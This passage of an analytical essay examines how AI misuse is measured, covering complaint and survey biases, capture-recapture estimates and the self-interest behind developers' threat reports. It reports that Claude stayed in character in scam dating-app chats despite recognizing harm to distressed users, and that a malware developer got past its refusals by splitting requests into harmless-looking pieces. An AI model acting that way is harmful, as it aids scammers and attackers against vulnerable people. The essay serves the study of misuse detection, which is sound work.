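How a source identifies AI misuse can matter more than how many reports it collects. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for example, may receive Martin's report and his exact losses, but Martin thought he was writing to a woman. If he doesn't mention AI, a search of the complaints for "AI" or "chatbot" won't find his. The search would find complaints from people who noticed something odd about a voice or face, so it probably undercounts text scams more than deepfakes.

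Surveys reach people who never complained to anyone, but they can overcount. Suppose 20 of 2,000 respondents have received a call from a cloned voice, and 15 of them realize it. If 3% of the other 1,980 wrongly think an ordinary scam call used AI, about 59 more people will report one. The measured rate would be 3.7%, when the true rate was 1%. A survey about AI-written messages could easily undercount instead, because few people would recognize one.

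A detector can flag AI-written text whether or not victims noticed it. But Columbia's estimate that AI writes more than half of spam measures emails rather than losses, so a message nobody opens counts as much as one that causes a large loss. Gressel and colleagues' interviews are good evidence that AI use is common inside scam operations, but the interviewees weren't a random sample of the world's scammers.

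These sources also count different things. The dating-app studio is one case in Anthropic's report. An incident database might have recorded one event or none, while a survey of every user could have counted thousands of people. Adding these totals, or dividing one by another, would produce a nearly meaningless number.

Developers and outsiders sometimes find the same operation. OpenAI notes in its February report that the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public alerts about the scam in which fake lawyers offered to recover victims' money. Police can issue such a warning without knowing which chatbot wrote the messages. If researchers could match enough cases this way, they could try to estimate how many operations neither side has found.

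### Estimating the operations nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Suppose developers, the insiders, have found 400 misuse operations. Journalists, police and researchers, the outsiders, have found 50, and ten operations are on both lists. (All these numbers are invented.) The insiders found ten of the outsiders' 50 cases, or 20%. If they found 20% of all operations, the total is 2,000:

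Estimated total = (insiders' cases × outsiders' cases) ÷ cases on both lists = (400 × 50) ÷ 10 = 2,000

The two lists contain 440 different operations, so the estimated total of 2,000 implies that another 1,560 remain undiscovered. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total is rough because it relies on only 50 outside cases. Chance alone gives it a 95% range of about 1,200 to 3,600.

The more serious problem is the assumption that being on one list makes an operation no more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails because some operations are more conspicuous than others. A campaign with hundreds of fake accounts is easier for both a developer and a reporter to find, while a careful scammer may escape both. The next table has the same totals, but the true number of operations is 9,000.

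| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that exist | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Found by insiders | 48 | 352 | 400 |
| Found by outsiders | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

The formula still gives 2,000, less than a quarter of the true number. Nearly all the matches come from the 200 conspicuous operations, of which insiders find 24% and outsiders 20%. Insiders find only 4% of the quiet operations and outsiders about 0.1%, so the matches provide almost no information about them.

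Researchers could try to fix this by estimating each group separately. That would work here if they knew the exact expected overlaps. In practice, there is about a two-in-three chance that no quiet operation would appear on both lists, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

Tips cause a similar error. If five of the ten matches exist only because outsiders told a developer about them, then without those tips the developers would have found 395 operations and matched five, and the estimate would be 3,950. Both outside leads that Anthropic names would create such matches if the organizations that sent them were on the outsiders' list.

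Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If developers mostly find text operations and reporters mostly find public images, the lists will share few cases even if together they cover most of what exists. Researchers may also miss a match because the same case has different names on the two lists. Anthropic, for instance, gives its own number to a Russian espionage group that outside researchers have linked to Midnight Blizzard. If ten more of the 50 outside cases were on the developers' list under other names, the estimate would fall to 1,000.

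Developers don't publish complete lists of the operations they have found, so nobody can yet make this estimate with real figures. An estimate based on the 44 cases in Anthropic's September report would be worse than no estimate, because Anthropic chose those cases for being notable.

### Publicity, policy and use to defenders

Critics can fairly argue that threat reports serve the companies that write them. The clearest example is OpenAI's June 2026 report on accounts that probably came from China, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. It introduces the findings with OpenAI's mission to build "democratic AI". One group of accounts wrote posts and made images claiming that data centers were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centers, and local opposition can delay them.

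Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry. Five days after OpenAI's report came out, a think tank's policy brief, FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), used it as evidence and called data centers a "ripe topic for foreign interference".

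OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes specific behavior, including invented Chinese immigrant personas and requests for code to automate logins across several social networks. OpenAI also called the underlying debate legitimate. A foreign campaign can repeat a complaint that residents already have, so evidence that some accounts came from China doesn't show that the complaint started there.

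Anthropic also benefits from some of its own conclusions. All seven labs in its section on distillation are Chinese competitors, and it advises readers to buy AI access only through authorized channels. In its biology section, it concludes that developers need to retain data and verify users, which supports a retention rule that some of its customers dislike. The cases are relevant to those policies, but Anthropic should expect readers to ask for more evidence when it benefits from the conclusion.

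Still, Anthropic includes failures that are useful to other companies and that a report written purely for publicity would probably leave out. In a few of the sampled conversations on the dating apps, some with users who had disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character anyway. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but did less well when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

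Earlier findings have also helped later investigations. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website that attacked Chinese dissidents and linked it to a known Chinese influence network. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement later described a site that called itself a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", an unusual name that also appeared in the exposed site's logo. The matching name helped OpenAI connect the user's claims to the network. OpenAI also recognized the people behind "Stop News" when they returned a year after it first wrote about them. By then, they had tried using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

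Outside reporting can also help a developer interpret what it finds on its own platform. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. Three years later, Anthropic found someone using Claude to build a platform with closely matching features. The journalists' work helped Anthropic understand what the product might be for, and Anthropic's logs supported their reporting.

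Reporters can sometimes check a developer's claims too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) accused Russian users of promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliates. The institute rejected OpenAI's claim. The researchers' statements support part of OpenAI's case, but only OpenAI has the records that connect the accounts to Russia.

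Proof that a stranger used a published indicator to stop an attack is harder to find. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of app packages, all of which other companies can search for, but it doesn't say whether any of them found something. It sent the details of how the apps evaded store reviews directly to Apple and Google, and companies also shared the tip about Kenya privately. Private sharing may therefore be more useful immediately than publication, partly because operators can also use a public list to learn what to change.

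A company's policy aims seem most likely to affect which cases it chooses to report and how it introduces them. A domain, a hashtag or a post that matches an account's output deserves more trust than a claim about a trend, because others can check it.

### What a more informative report would disclose

A developer could make its reports much more useful without publishing anyone's conversations. The simplest improvement would be to state how many operations it found in each category and how many of those it describes. Anthropic's scam case would mean something very different if it were one of three than if it were one of 3,000. The developer should also group linked accounts, so that 29 accounts with one owner count as one operation.

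Developers should say what first drew their attention to each case. If they cite an "internal investigation", they should give the reason for it, even if it is only "a partner's tip" or "a classifier". It would also help if they published the total number of outside leads, how many came from victims, police, researchers and other companies, and how many led to action. Case studies alone would not reveal, for example, that a developer had acted on only ten of 5,000 reports from victims.

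To tell whether misuse rose or detection improved, a company could run the same detector on both periods. In the invented example above, the old detector would catch 100 higher-risk and 200 lower-risk attackers in the second half, as in the first, so the higher-risk share would stay at 33%. The company can do this only if it runs the old detector alongside the new one or still has the earlier logs. At the least, it could publish the dates of major changes to its classifiers.

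Random checks would find some of what the detectors miss. Suppose automated systems and a small team examined 10,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no scams. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or up to 30,000 scam accounts on a service with 100 million. The check would also miss any operator whose prompts look as innocent as Elena's messages. But it would put an upper limit on the rate of misuse that reviewers can recognize, which can't be calculated from a set of selected cases.

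Developers should publish their mistakes too, including how many bans they reversed on appeal and which shared indicators turned out to be wrong. Indicators would be easier to use in a downloadable file like Meta's, with the date of each observation and the company's confidence in it. Developers should keep some details private, such as the exact score that triggers a review, because a scammer who knew it could test messages until they scored just below it. Publishing totals wouldn't help the scammer, for example that a company banned 600 scam operations in six months, 40 of them after outside tips.
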